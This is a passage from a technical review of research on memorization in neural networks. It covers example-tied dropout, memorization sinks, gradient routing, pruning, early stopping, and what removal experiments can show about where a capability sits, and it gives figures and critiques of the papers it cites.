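|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 84.2 | 2.9 | 86.9 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 86.9 | 2.8 | 88.2 | 3.0 |
| 0.3 | 87.1 | 2.9 | 90.8 | 3.1 |
| 0.4 | 89.9 | 3.1 | 91.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 92.0 | 3.9 | 93.6 | 4.7 |
| 0.6 | 93.0 | 4.9 | 95.0 | 6.9 |

With more shared neurons, the network keeps more of the clean images but also more of the false labels. At $p_{\text{mem}}=0.2$, raising the shared fraction from 0.1 to 0.6 saves about 3,600 clean images and brings back about 200 false labels. That looks like a good trade, but the grid doesn't include test accuracy, so it can't show which setting gives the best classifier. (The main CIFAR-10 result matches the cell for a shared fraction of 0.3, although elsewhere the paper gives the same figures for 0.4.)

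The researchers then compared example-tied dropout with two other ways of training with only part of the network. With ordinary dropout at a rate of 0.4, the network fitted all the clean images and 99.5% of the false labels, about as many as their sparse network with 40% of the weights. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the researchers measured example-tied dropout after removing neurons. Before the removal, that network had also fitted 99.3% of the false labels, so the method's advantage is that it provides a known set of neurons to remove.

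### Is the result better than ordinary training?

The rise in test accuracy from 79.3% to 82.7% isn't enough to answer this question. The 79.3% seems to come from the same network with its tied neurons on, and Maini and colleagues give no test accuracy for a network trained in the ordinary way. Leaving the tied neurons on may also make the starting point unusually poor. A test image has no tied neurons of its own, so any choice of them is arbitrary, and their output may add noise.

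In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) compared example-tied dropout with ordinary training. They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 of the training images (2%) corrupted. After example-tied dropout, the shared neurons classified 88.0% of clean test images correctly and gave 57.0% of the corrupted images their true labels. An ordinary network scored 89.9% and 35.3%. The method therefore recovered many more true labels, but its test accuracy was about two points lower, which the researchers attribute to the difference between the network used in training and the one used afterwards. With 10% of the images corrupted, an ordinary network's accuracy could suffer more, and example-tied dropout might score higher on both measures.

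The advantage also depends on the network. For a vision transformer trained on SVHN, Schoepf and colleagues report that the product of the two accuracies was about 51% with either kind of training. They note that this transformer resisted random errors better than the ResNet-9, which left less for the method to improve.

These figures are averages over three kinds of corruption: random wrong labels, labels swapped between two classes, and a visual trigger added to images that all receive the same label. Example-tied dropout works well on the random labels but fails on the trigger. The trigger and label go together in every poisoned image, so the shared neurons learn the link, and removing the tied neurons does not remove it. The method separates patterns that many examples share from details that belong to one example. This separates correct labels from wrong ones only when the errors are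 random.

To deal with triggers, Schoepf and colleagues add the extra neurons after ordinary training, once someone has identified at least some of the corrupted images. They first train the original neurons to stop giving those images their false labels. Then they train the enlarged network on all the data, tying the known corrupted images to a single set of added neurons and every other image to a random set. Finally, they discard the added neurons. Averaged over runs in which they had identified between 10% and 100% of the corrupted images, this raised the share of corrupted images that the network labeled correctly to 81.2%, and test accuracy was 90.5%. When they replaced the redirection with ordinary fine-tuning, the network still labeled 77.3% of the corrupted images correctly, so most of the improvement over the ordinary network did not come from the added neurons.

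Nanfack and Belilovsky found that example-tied dropout did better than ordinary training on a different measure, accuracy on the group of test examples that the network classifies worst. In CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, and networks that predict hair color tend to get them wrong. With example-tied dropout, a ResNet-50's accuracy on the worst group was 75.6%, compared with 69.1% with ordinary training. The method also did better on four other datasets, including chest X-rays and pairs of sentences.

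These gains depend on careful tuning. On CelebA, with a tied fraction of 0.1, raising the shared fraction from 0.2 to 0.5 lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.7% to 56.1%, well below that of ordinary training.

### Why memorized stories are harder to prune than random strings

A false label conflicts with other examples, which helps to drive it out of the shared neurons. *Memorization Sinks* first tested whether the lack of such conflict in memorized prose makes passages harder to remove from an ordinarily trained language model.

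The researchers trained a model with about 344 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. One version of the training data included 100 stories that appeared 128 times each, and the other attached strings of random tokens to the 100 repeated stories. Both versions also contained 20,000 stories that appeared once. The researchers then removed neurons with Hard Concrete and integrated gradients, two of the methods Chang and colleagues had compared, and measured how much the loss rose on the repeated text and on stories the model had not trained on.

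Both methods damaged the model more when the repeated text was ordinary stories than when it was random strings. Integrated gradients removed the random strings very effectively with little damage, but it worked poorly on the stories. The researchers conclude that ordinary training leads the model to use the same parts of the network for memorized prose and general language ability.

Part of the difference may come from measuring forgetting by the rise in loss. Even perfect removal raises the loss on a story only to the level of an unseen story. The loss on random tokens can rise much further, because a model that hasn't memorized them can't predict them. This limit would make removal look less successful for stories, but it doesn't obviously explain why removing neurons did more harm to the rest of the model.

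A proof for a simple two-layer linear network suggests why training might prefer to mix the two. Under certain starting conditions, gradient descent on such a network ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, counted in the single matrix that the two layers multiply out to. Suppose the general solution has $k$ components with strengths $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, and memorizing a passage requires a change of size $\Delta$ in the output. Storing it in a new, separate component adds $\Delta^2$ to the sum. Spreading it over the existing components and one new one adds at most

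$$\frac{2\Delta}{k+1}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i+\frac{\Delta^2}{k+1}$$

With three components of strength 0.1 and a change of size 2, separate storage adds 4, while spreading adds at most 1.3. Training would therefore not produce the separate solution, the one that would be easy to delete.

The proof assumes both solutions fit all the training data exactly. This is a strong assumption, because changing the general components would normally change the model's predictions for other text too. The proof shows a possible cause of entanglement but doesn't establish that language models store passages this way.

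### Blocking gradients

One way to prevent the mixing is to control which weights each piece of data can change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this in *Gradient Routing* by masking gradients. All the neurons stay on when the network makes a prediction, but a mask blocks the gradient outside a chosen region when training computes the changes to the weights. They used the method mainly to isolate what a network learns about particular subjects. In one experiment, they directed what a small language model learned from stories about forests and trees mainly to extra neurons, then deleted those neurons.

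When only some of the forest stories were labelled, this method removed what the model had learned about forests better than retraining without the labelled stories did. Cloud and colleagues suggest that the model also used the extra neurons to predict the unlabelled forest stories, so the rest of the network learned less about forests. The method also made the model worse at predicting other stories, and this effect grew as they routed more text.

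*Memorization Sinks* reports a similar experiment in which repeated stories could change only the neurons reserved for memorization, and all other stories could change only the remaining, general neurons. Even before any neurons were removed, the model predicted new stories worse than an ordinary model, because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated stories. Deleting the reserved neurons made its predictions even worse, and this damage grew as training went on.

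The second problem is that the general neurons come to depend on the reserved ones, because both contribute to the output during training. Suppose the right output for an ordinary story is 10 and the reserved neurons happen to add 3. Training then adjusts the general neurons until they add 7. Deleting the reserved neurons lowers the output to 7, even though those neurons never trained on an ordinary story. The researchers call this co-adaptation. Cloud and colleagues repair this kind of damage with a few steps of fine-tuning after the deletion.

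To make a memory safe to delete, training must therefore control where the network stores it and also ensure that the other neurons learn to work without the neurons that will be removed.

### Tying passages to sink neurons

The memorization sinks in the paper's title address both problems by bringing back example-tied dropout. In each feed-forward layer, some neurons are shared, meaning they are always on and learn from every passage. The rest are the sinks. Each passage has an identifying number that determines which sinks are on while the model trains on it. Every copy of a passage has the same number, so it uses the same sinks. Since different passages use different sinks, the shared neurons can't come to depend on any particular sinks.

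In the main TinyStories experiment, each feed-forward layer had 4,096 neurons. About 2,870 were shared and 1,230 were sinks. Each story used about 370 of the sinks. As with images, there were far fewer sinks than training examples, so each sink served many stories.

The aim is to protect memories from being overwritten. The training data contained 32,800 stories, counting repeats, and each repeated story accounted for 128 of them. The other 32,672 could all change the shared neurons, but only about 9,800 of them could change a given sink. To observe the effect, the researchers showed a model one repeated story every 40 training steps. In ordinary training, the model kept learning and partly forgetting the story, so its loss on the story swung up and down. With sinks, the swings were smaller later in training.

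The paper also proves that memories build up in the sinks if few enough other passages use those sinks. The proof assumes that no other passage continues with the memorized token, so training on other text always weakens the memory. This is unrealistic for common words such as "the", because other passages would reinforce the memory.

With the sinks removed, the model predicted new stories about as well as an ordinary model trained on the same data. It did better than a model trained without the repeated stories, so the shared neurons had learned something general from those stories. Removing neurons after ordinary training, using either Hard Concrete or integrated gradients to choose them, gave a worse balance between forgetting the repeated stories and predicting new ones.

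Removing the sinks erased only part of the memorization. An ordinary model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With the sinks removed, the loss was roughly 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorized them. For example, if the model that had not memorized the stories had a loss of 1.5 per token, it would typically give the right token a probability of about 22%. The model without its sinks would then have a loss of about 1.0, which corresponds to about 37%. So the shared neurons probably kept part of the memory, though they had started to lose it late in training, when the loss on the repeated stories began to rise.

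The method still works with some variation in its settings. It worked best when each story used 30% of the sinks and failed at 70%, where too many other stories could change each sink. It worsened predictions of new stories more in smaller models. When the researchers gave repeated stories a random wrong identifying number 10% of the time, the memorized content still collected in the sinks, but at 50% the separation was much weaker.

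### Larger language models

The largest model with sinks had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 2 billion tokens. The researchers also trained one with 360 million weights on 1 billion tokens. Most of the text came from SlimPajama, a large general collection, and the repeated part was 5,000 TinyStories documents. Repeating these helped ordinary models predict new children's stories, which were otherwise rare in the data, but also made the models memorize the repeated ones.

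With the sinks removed, the gap between the loss on new stories and the loss on repeated ones was at least 50% smaller than in ordinary models. The model also predicted new stories at least as well as models that saw each story only once. This is encouraging because simply weakening the model would have raised the loss on new stories too. But 2 billion tokens is very little training for a model of this size, and the researchers say they don't know how the method would affect abilities that appear only at larger scales.

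They also measured the loss on the stories and left tests of deliberate extraction to future work. A higher average loss makes word-for-word recitation less likely, but a story with a high average loss could still contain a few sentences the model can recite.

Another practical difficulty is recognizing near-copies. In the larger experiments, the researchers computed each document's identifying number from its exact tokens, so two copies of a news article that differ in one word would normally get different numbers and use different sinks. Only the shared neurons are sure to be on for both copies, and the common text could build up there as if it were a general pattern. This resembles the problem with triggers in images, and avoiding it would require recognizing near-copies before training.

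### Designed separation and ordinary storage

The success of example-tied dropout doesn't confirm the finding that Maini and colleagues present as its basis, which is that a few neurons seem to be responsible for each false label in an ordinary network. Training stores a false label wherever other examples are least likely to erase it. The method creates such a place, so we would expect the label to end up there whether an ordinary network stores it in five neurons or five hundred.

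The evidence is mixed on whether ordinary training stores memories separately. The repeated stories were hard to prune from a model trained without sinks, which suggests that it did not store them in separate neurons. The random strings could be pruned much more cleanly, so ordinary training may well separate some memories from the rest of the network, particularly those that have little in common with other text.

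Networks with assigned neurons could still help to settle the question for images, because researchers know which neurons were assigned to memorize each image. They could leave those neurons on and run the greedy search of Maini and colleagues on a mislabelled image of a frog, to see whether it selects the channels tied to that image. They could also vary how many channels each image gets and check whether the number of removals changes with it. If the search chose other channels, or removed about five however many were assigned, a low count in an ordinary network would be weak evidence of how many neurons store the label. Maini and colleagues do not report such a test.

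## What removal costs on clean and rare examples

A network can forget planted wrong labels without harm, but atypical examples have correct labels. If memorizing them helps the network with new data, removing what it memorized will make it worse on rare cases. A good theoretical argument and some direct evidence suggest that memorizing atypical examples does help, although the measured benefit is modest.

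### Why memorizing a single example can help

Feldman's 2019 argument rests on four premises:

1. A class is a collection of subgroups. "Bird" covers ducks on water, ostriches, and small birds half hidden in leaves.
2. Many subgroups are so rare that the training set contains only one example of each.
3. The rest of the data doesn't settle the right label for such a subgroup. If the other birds were enough to recognize an ostrich, the network wouldn't need to memorize one.
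4. Nobody can tell from a single example how common its subgroup is.

A network that fails to fit the only ostrich in its training set will probably get other ostriches wrong too. Ostriches alone hardly affect its overall accuracy, but thousands of equally rare subgroups may together make up a noticeable share of new data. If the network can't fit only the useful single examples, the best policy is to fit them all, including oddities that will never recur.

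Feldman also calculates the cost of not doing so. Suppose that the training set has $n$ examples, and that the network gives the wrong label to $K$ of the examples that are the only ones from their subgroup. In the simplest version of his model, this raises the expected error on new data by at least $\tau_1K$, where

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

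Here $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subgroup, and the averages are over the frequencies that subgroups might have. The ratio $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subgroup that appears exactly once among $n$ examples.

A training set might have 50,000 photographs, 5,000 of which are each the only one from their subgroup. If $\tau_1$ is 1 in 50,000, getting all 5,000 wrong adds 10 percentage points to the error. If $\tau_1$ is 1 in 5 million, it adds only a tenth of a point. So the argument depends on there being many subgroups with a frequency near $1/n$. In data made up of common types and a few freak cases, a lone example is almost certainly a freak case, and memorizing it barely reduces the error.

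In this model, fitting a freak case is also harmless, because its label affects only its own subgroup. But a frog mislabelled "truck" belongs to a common subgroup, and Zhang and colleagues found that real networks' test error rises steadily with the share of random labels. Feldman's argument explains why a network should fit rare examples, but it doesn't show that fitting wrong labels is harmless.

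### Removing the memorized examples from the data

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang tested the argument by deleting highly memorized examples from the training set and training new networks on the rest. On ImageNet, deleting the roughly 32% of images with a memorization score of 0.3 or more lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with about 2.6 points when the same number of images were deleted at random.

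The memorized images therefore helped slightly more than random ones, even though some were mislabelled. Most of the 3.4-point drop, however, came from losing a third of the data.

To look for the mechanism, the researchers then searched for pairs in which a memorized training image made a large difference to how the model classified one particular test image. On CIFAR-100, fewer than 1,000 of the 50,000 training images were in such pairs, yet training without them lowered test accuracy by about 2.5 points, roughly as much as deleting 11,000 random images. Feldman's argument predicts this result, but some loss was inevitable because the researchers selected the images for their effect on the same test set.

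CIFAR-100 may also exaggerate the benefit of memorization, because its test set contains many near-copies of training images, and memorizing an image helps a network classify its near-copy. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) found that discouraging a network from memorizing did less damage on a version of the dataset with the near-copies replaced.

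These experiments measure how much worse a network performs when an example is left out of training. Pruning could do less harm, because what the network learned about feathers from the ostrich might survive in other neurons, or more harm, because the deleted neurons may have other functions.

### Wrong labels and rare cases look alike

A mislabelled frog and an unusual bird can both have high memorization scores. A removal method that targets examples only because the network had to memorize them therefore can't remove the frog without risking the loss of the bird.

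On CIFAR-10, example-tied dropout made the network forget many unusual clean images along with the wrong labels. Maini and colleagues call the impact on clean examples minor, but if Feldman is right, these are the images worth memorizing. Test accuracy still rose, so in that experiment forgetting wrong labels helped more than forgetting unusual images hurt.

That balance depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose that forgetting a wrong label wins back $g$ correct answers on new data on average, forgetting a rare case loses $c$, and a share $q$ of the forgotten examples is mislabelled. Forgetting them all pays off only if

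$$q\,g>(1-q)\,c$$

If $g$ and $c$ are equal, more than half of the forgotten examples must be mislabelled for removal to raise accuracy. Planting wrong labels in a tenth of the training set makes this condition easy to meet. In an ordinary dataset, where most memorized examples may well be correctly labelled, the same method could lower accuracy.

A method that also checked how many training images resemble the memorized one could often distinguish mislabelled examples from rare ones. The mislabelled frog has thousands of similar images with a different label, while the odd bird has hardly any similar images. The method would still fail on a mislabelled example that resembles no other image, because it would look the same as one from a rare subgroup.

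### What ordinary pruning forgets

Engineers who prune a network to save computation also change what it has memorized, even though they aren't looking for memories. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) studied a standard procedure in which engineers train a network, delete the weights closest to zero, reset the learning rate to an earlier value, train again, and repeat until few enough weights are left.

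After every deletion, the network trains on the full dataset again, including the wrong labels, so it can relearn whatever it lost. If the final network doesn't reproduce the wrong labels, the remaining weights probably can't fit them. This is very different from deleting a memorizing neuron without retraining the rest.

The researchers grouped training examples by how far the network's predicted probabilities were from the label early in training. A large distance marks an example that is hard, unusual or mislabelled. On standard datasets, pruning to the level that gave the best accuracy on new data kept or improved the network's fit to nearly all groups. The loss on the hardest fifth of examples changed 3.5 to 71 times as much as the loss on the rest. Pruning to this level therefore helped the network fit unusual examples.

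On CIFAR-10, a VGG-16 network with 99% of its weights pruned did slightly better on test images than the full network, although it fitted most groups of training images worse, especially some of the hardest. Jin, Carbin and colleagues suspected that some of these images had wrong labels, and tested the idea by deliberately mislabeling training images.

With 15%, 30% and 60% of the labels wrong, pruning VGG-16 to the best level improved its performance on test images by 5.2%, 16.1% and 34.6%. In the full network, the average loss was only 0.03 to 0.13 higher on mislabelled images than on correctly labelled ones. In the pruned networks the gap was 1.38 to 2.97, so they had largely stopped fitting the wrong labels while still fitting the right ones.

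In one control on the standard data, a VGG-16 that went through all the extra rounds of training without losing any weights did as well as the pruned network, as long as the pruned one kept more than 1% of its weights, so most of the benefit there came from longer training. In another control, on data with wrong labels, a narrower network behaved much like a pruned one, so having fewer weights seems to be what prevents the network from fitting those labels.

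A network has to lose most of its weights before this happens. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 fitted the mislabelled images worse than the full network only when it kept less than 10% of its weights. Above that level, it fitted them slightly better. The sparse network of Maini and colleagues had 40% of the usual weights, well above that level.

Moderate pruning can even reduce test accuracy. He, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Sparse Double Descent*, trained networks on data with wrong labels and removed more and more weights. Test accuracy first fell, then rose, then fell again. They attribute the first fall to increased overfitting, the rise to the network no longer being able to fit the wrong labels, and the last fall to the loss of useful information. Jin, Carbin and colleagues concentrate on the best level of pruning. Someone without clean validation data might miss that level and stop during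 the first fall, with a network less accurate than the original.

For *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (2019), Hooker, Courville and colleagues trained 30 networks at each level of pruning and looked for images on which the pruned networks' most common answer differed from that of the unpruned ones. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but a disproportionate share of the affected images were atypical or mislabelled, showed several objects, or required fine distinctions.

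This is much the same mixture that Feldman and Zhang found among highly memorized images. It is weaker evidence about memory, because any disturbance to a network first changes the answers it was least certain about. But it shows that average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy on rare cases falls, so a removal experiment should report accuracy on rare cases separately.

### Pruning followed by fine-tuning

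Jin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning for Robust DNNs*, try to separate good training data from bad before they prune. Their method has four steps:

1. For each training example, multiply each neuron's activation in one layer by the gradient of the network's output with respect to it. The size of the product estimates how much the neuron contributes to the output.
2. Sort the examples into two clusters by these contributions, and treat one cluster as high-quality and the other as noisy.
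3. Fit a linear regression that predicts an example's cluster from the neurons' activations, and delete the 15% of neurons with the largest coefficients.
4. Fine-tune the network on the high-quality cluster only.

They tested it on CIFAR-10 after adding noise to half the training examples. According to the abstract, the noise was in the labels, but according to the description of the experiments, it was in the images. If it was in the images, the network had no wrong labels to memorize, and the results concern noisy images instead.

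The original network classified 69.4% of the test images correctly. After pruning and 30 epochs of fine-tuning, it reached 80.2%, while a new network trained for 60 epochs on the high-quality cluster reached 73.0%. The researchers also compared their method with four simpler ways of choosing neurons, which use each neuron's activity on noisy images relative to high-quality ones. The results suggest that the precise choice of neurons doesn't explain the improvement, although the researchers credit it.

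| How the neurons were chosen | Test accuracy after pruning (%) | After fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 24.2 | 80.2 |
| Average activation | 47.1 | 79.7 |
| Root mean square activation | 50.7 | 78.9 |
| How often the neuron is active | 54.8 | 78.5 |
| Spread of activations | 41.4 | 79.9 |

Every selection damaged the network badly, and fine-tuning brought all five to within two percentage points of each other. With a quarter of the training data, the regression method cut the network's accuracy to 10%, no better than guessing, and fine-tuning raised it to 61.2%. Two of the simpler methods ended slightly higher, at 62.2% and 63.0%.

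Jin, Chen and colleagues take the large drop in accuracy after pruning as a sign that they had found the neurons most affected by noise. But removing neurons that store only noise should not reduce accuracy on clean images. A simpler explanation is that the regression ranks neurons by the absolute size of their coefficients, so pruning is as likely to remove a neuron that responds mainly to good images as one that responds mainly to bad ones.

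Fine-tuning clearly produces the gain, but we don't know whether pruning adds anything, because the researchers don't report fine-tuning the original network without pruning it first. Comparing the fine-tuned network with the retrained one doesn't answer this either, because the fine-tuned network had already trained for 60 epochs on all the data, so it had seen more images and trained for longer. At three of the eight noise levels tested, the network retrained on the high-quality cluster was clearly less accurate than the original network. Either the sorting was poor, or discarding so much data reduced accuracy more than the noise did.

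### Stopping before the network memorizes

Preventing memorization may be easier than undoing it. If a network learns the clean labels before the wrong ones, someone can stop training in between. This method, called early stopping, doesn't require finding the memorizing neurons.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured this order in a simple network with two hidden layers. They trained it on MNIST digits for 200 epochs, in batches of 256 images, and varied the share of wrong labels. The table shows averages over ten runs, and all values except the epoch are percentages.

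| Wrong labels | Mislabelled digits given their true label at epoch 5 | Best test accuracy | Epoch of the best | Final test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 96.3 | 97.3 | 5.6 | 85.5 |
| 40 | 95.7 | 96.5 | 4.9 | 65.9 |
| 60 | 93.8 | 94.8 | 4.1 | 43.0 |
| 80 | 82.8 | 86.3 | 3.1 | 20.0 |

At epoch 5, the network gave no more than 3% of the mislabelled digits their false labels. It began memorizing false labels in larger numbers around epochs 10 to 12 and had learned half of them by about epochs 18 to 23. Stopping training at the best point would have avoided nearly all the damage, even with 80% of the labels wrong.

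Knowing when to stop is harder without true labels for the test images. Baygorrea and Gomes tried stopping when the network's predictions were, on average, furthest from both complete uncertainty and complete confidence. This worked about as well as established stopping rules when up to 40% of the labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% and above.

Early stopping also relies on the errors being random. In another experiment, each wrong label was the next digit up, so a mislabelled 3 was always labelled 4. With 40% of the labels changed this way, the network gave 21% of the mislabelled digits their false labels after one epoch. It made the same mistake on digits whose labels were correct, so it had started to learn the error as a rule and was not yet memorizing individual images. Stopping early does not reliably prevent the network from learning such a rule.

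Stopping early doesn't protect rare examples either. With clean labels, the network reached its best test accuracy, 98.6%, after 109 epochs on average, so it was still learning something useful long after epoch 5. That may include unusual digits, although Baygorrea and Gomes didn't track these separately. With 20% of the labels wrong, the best accuracy was 97.3%, partly because there were fewer correct labels to learn from.

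### When wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu found the reverse order in modular arithmetic, where their networks fitted mislabelled pairs faster than clean ones early in training. This held with several optimizers and at every width they report. They used full-batch training, in which each weight update uses the whole training set.

They explain this with the gradients of the two groups. Let $g_c$ and $g_n$ be the gradients of the total loss on the clean and the mislabelled examples, and $n_c$ and $n_n$ the numbers of examples. A small training step lowers the average loss in each group in proportion to

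$$s_c=\frac{g_c\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{n_c},\qquad s_n=\frac{g_n\cdot(g_c+g_n)}{n_n}$$

Suppose there are 900 clean and 100 mislabelled examples, with $g_c\cdot g_c=100$, $g_n\cdot g_n=60$ and $g_c\cdot g_n=-20$. Then $s_c$ is 80/900, or about 0.09, and $s_n$ is 40/100, or 0.4. Each group slows the fall in the other's loss, but the loss on a mislabelled example still falls more than four times as fast as the loss on a clean one, because the mislabelled group's total decrease is divided among fewer examples.

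With small batches, each training step includes different mislabelled examples, and a change that helps the network fit one random label rarely helps it fit another. Liu and Lu therefore expect the effect to weaken or disappear. Small batches are the norm for large datasets, so their result is not a strong objection to early stopping in practice.

They also report the effect for MNIST, but their figures there don't show it. With 5% of the labels wrong, a three-layer network matched 10.87% of the false labels and 2.86% of the clean ones after the first full-batch step. A network that had memorized nothing would get almost the same results. If it misclassified 97.14% of digits, and the false labels were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would match 97.14/9 = 10.8% of the false labels by chance. After the second step, accuracy on clean labels was 46.29%, which gives a chance rate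 of 6.0%, and the network matched 6.47% of the false labels. The figures with 20% of the labels wrong fit the same calculation.

Random matches are too rare to explain the result in modular arithmetic, which has 113 possible answers. But images of the same digit look alike and share a label, so their gradients reinforce each other from the start, while clean sums that share a number never share an answer. This difference probably matters when comparing sums with photographs and digits. Wang and colleagues also gave the lack of shared answers as the reason mislabelled pairs come first.

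### Penalizing memorization directly

Becker and colleagues try to prevent memorization without stopping training early. They assign every training image a second, random label and add an extra output layer trained to predict it from the network's final features. Since the random labels are unrelated to the images, the layer can predict them only if the features identify individual images. In a vision transformer trained normally on ImageNet, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly.

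To reduce memorization, they train the rest of the network to make the extra layer fail. If $\hat p$ is the probability that the extra layer gives to an image's random label, they add $\lambda\log(1-\hat p)$ to the loss, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This term falls as $\hat p$ approaches 1, so minimizing it would reward the extra layer for succeeding. The sign in the paper's formula therefore appears to be a slip. The intended penalty grows as the extra layer becomes more confident in the image's random label.

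On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5%, to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when the researchers reshuffled the random labels at every epoch so that no network could learn them. With 10% of the real labels wrong, the penalty lowered accuracy on the false labels, left accuracy on the correct ones high, and improved test accuracy substantially. Strong weight decay also prevented the network from fitting the false labels.

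On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy in both a convolutional network and a vision transformer. On ImageNet, it helped only when the network trained on a large part of the dataset. Becker and colleagues conclude that memorization helps when the data covers its subgroups poorly, much as Feldman argued.

The CIFAR-100 result is weaker support than it seems. The penalty reduced the extra layer's accuracy to chance, but training accuracy stayed the same while test accuracy fell. The gap between the two equals the average leave-one-out score, so the network memorized more in Feldman's sense. Becker and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.08) between their measure and the leave-one-out scores for individual CIFAR-100 images. The extra layer tests whether an image can be identified from its features, while the leave-one-out score measures whether the network needed that image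 in training to learn its label.

The penalty can also move memorization instead of removing it. When the researchers applied it to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, extra output layers attached to layers 2 to 6 predicted the random labels better than before. Applying it to all 12 layers prevented this but no longer improved test accuracy.

The most direct evidence about rare cases comes from ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few training images. With a strong penalty, the network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, while larger classes improved only sometimes. A feature that only a handful of images share nearly identifies each of them, so a penalty on identifying images will tend to suppress it. The network failed even on whole classes with dozens of images, which should be easier to protect than Feldman's subgroups with only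 one.

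## What a removal experiment shows about where a capability is located

Researchers who remove a memory from a network usually also want to say where it was. Their argument tends to run like this:

1. When they switch off a certain set of parts, the network loses some behaviour, such as giving a frog image its false label.
2. Its other behaviours survive.
3. Switching off a random set of the same size does much less.
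4. So the behaviour is located in the parts they switched off.

The conclusion can mean that the parts are necessary, sufficient or exclusive. They are necessary if the network can't produce the behaviour without them, sufficient if they can produce it without other parts specific to that behaviour, and exclusive if they do nothing else. Premises 1 and 3 are evidence of necessity and premise 2 is evidence of exclusivity, but none of the premises bears on sufficiency.

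*A Neural Model for Word Repetition* (2025) describes a small network that repeats words. Switching off just one unit, number 49, raised the error rate to as much as 80% for both real and invented words. In these errors, the network stopped before the end of the word. The network needed unit 49 to repeat words, but the unit seems to have kept the output going rather than stored any words.

To test whether parts of a network are sufficient for a capability, researchers would have to move them into another network instead of deleting them. Dankers and Titov's layer swaps tested only necessity. Moving layers the other way, from the network with memorized labels into its twin, would show whether the twin then produces those labels. If it didn't, the result would be hard to interpret, because the moved layers might depend on signals that only their original network produces.

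### Double dissociation

Neurologists have a stricter test for location, called double dissociation. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of speaking and singing. Some patients with damage in one area of the brain can speak but not sing, and others with damage elsewhere have the opposite problem. The second group rules out the possibility that singing is just the more fragile ability, the first to go after any damage.

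*Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same standard to artificial networks. Removing one set of directions must selectively impair one task, and removing another set must selectively impair the other. The researchers were looking for two routes in the word-repetition network, one for familiar words and one for new words. Removing single units gave only a single dissociation between them.

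The margin objection to Maini and colleagues' neuron counts is another form of this fragility problem. Pruning from both ends, as Doshi and colleagues did, addresses the problem in the same way as the second group of patients, so it gives stronger evidence than pruning from one end.

A double dissociation doesn't show that either group supports only one behaviour. Suppose the network needs 60 points of support for each of two behaviours. Group A supplies 70 points for the first and 30 for the second, and group B supplies 30 and 70. Removing A leaves the first behaviour with 30 points, so it fails, and the second with 70, so it survives. Removing B does the reverse. This is a perfect double dissociation, even though each group supplied 30 of the 100 points of support for the behaviour that survived its removal.

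### What the random set is compared with

The third premise depends on how easily a random removal can damage the behaviour. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, switched off growing numbers of randomly chosen units in three kinds of image classifier and tracked training accuracy. Networks trained on randomized labels lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true ones. A similar difference appeared among 200 networks with the same architecture, all trained on the same CIFAR-10 data with true labels. The five that generalized best withstood the removals better than the five that generalized worst.

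Their explanation is that memorizing takes up more of a network's capacity, so a random removal is more likely to hit something the network needs. Each false label could still depend on only a handful of neurons. Suppose every false label depends on its own five neurons and fails if any one of them is missing. Removing a random 10% of the neurons would then leave all five intact for only $0.9^5$, about 59%, of the labels, and the network would lose the other 41%. So the result counts against one small set of neurons shared by all false labels, but not against a separate small set for each. The same sensitivity could also occur without any localization if the network favored each false label over the alternatives by only a small margin.

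A random set can also be too easy a comparison. Methods for finding memorizing neurons often select ones with strong responses or large weights, while a random set will include many that contribute little to anything. Morcos and colleagues note that the size of a filter's weights is a good predictor of how much its removal matters. A fairer random set would therefore come from the same layers and match the chosen neurons in activity and weight size. The experiment should also measure general performance, because randomly removing attention heads from GPT-2 XL stopped recitation mainly by ruining the model's English.

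### Strong responses and important neurons

It is tempting to skip the removal and look for neurons that respond strongly to one kind of input. Morcos and colleagues tested whether such neurons matter more. They scored each unit by

$$\text{selectivity}=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activity for the class it responds to most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 9 for frogs and 1 for everything else scores 0.8.

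The most selective units were not the ones whose removal did the most damage. On MNIST, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. On CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. Removing a neuron that responds strongly to a memorized image of a frog may therefore do little damage.

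Later results were mixed. According to *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), one replication confirmed the finding when units were removed one at a time, but selectivity seemed beneficial when many were removed together. Redundancy could explain the difference, because a network can lose one of several similar units without much effect. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that removing class-selective neurons did more harm in the early epochs than later, so a unit that the trained network doesn't need may still have been important for learning.

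### When other parts compensate

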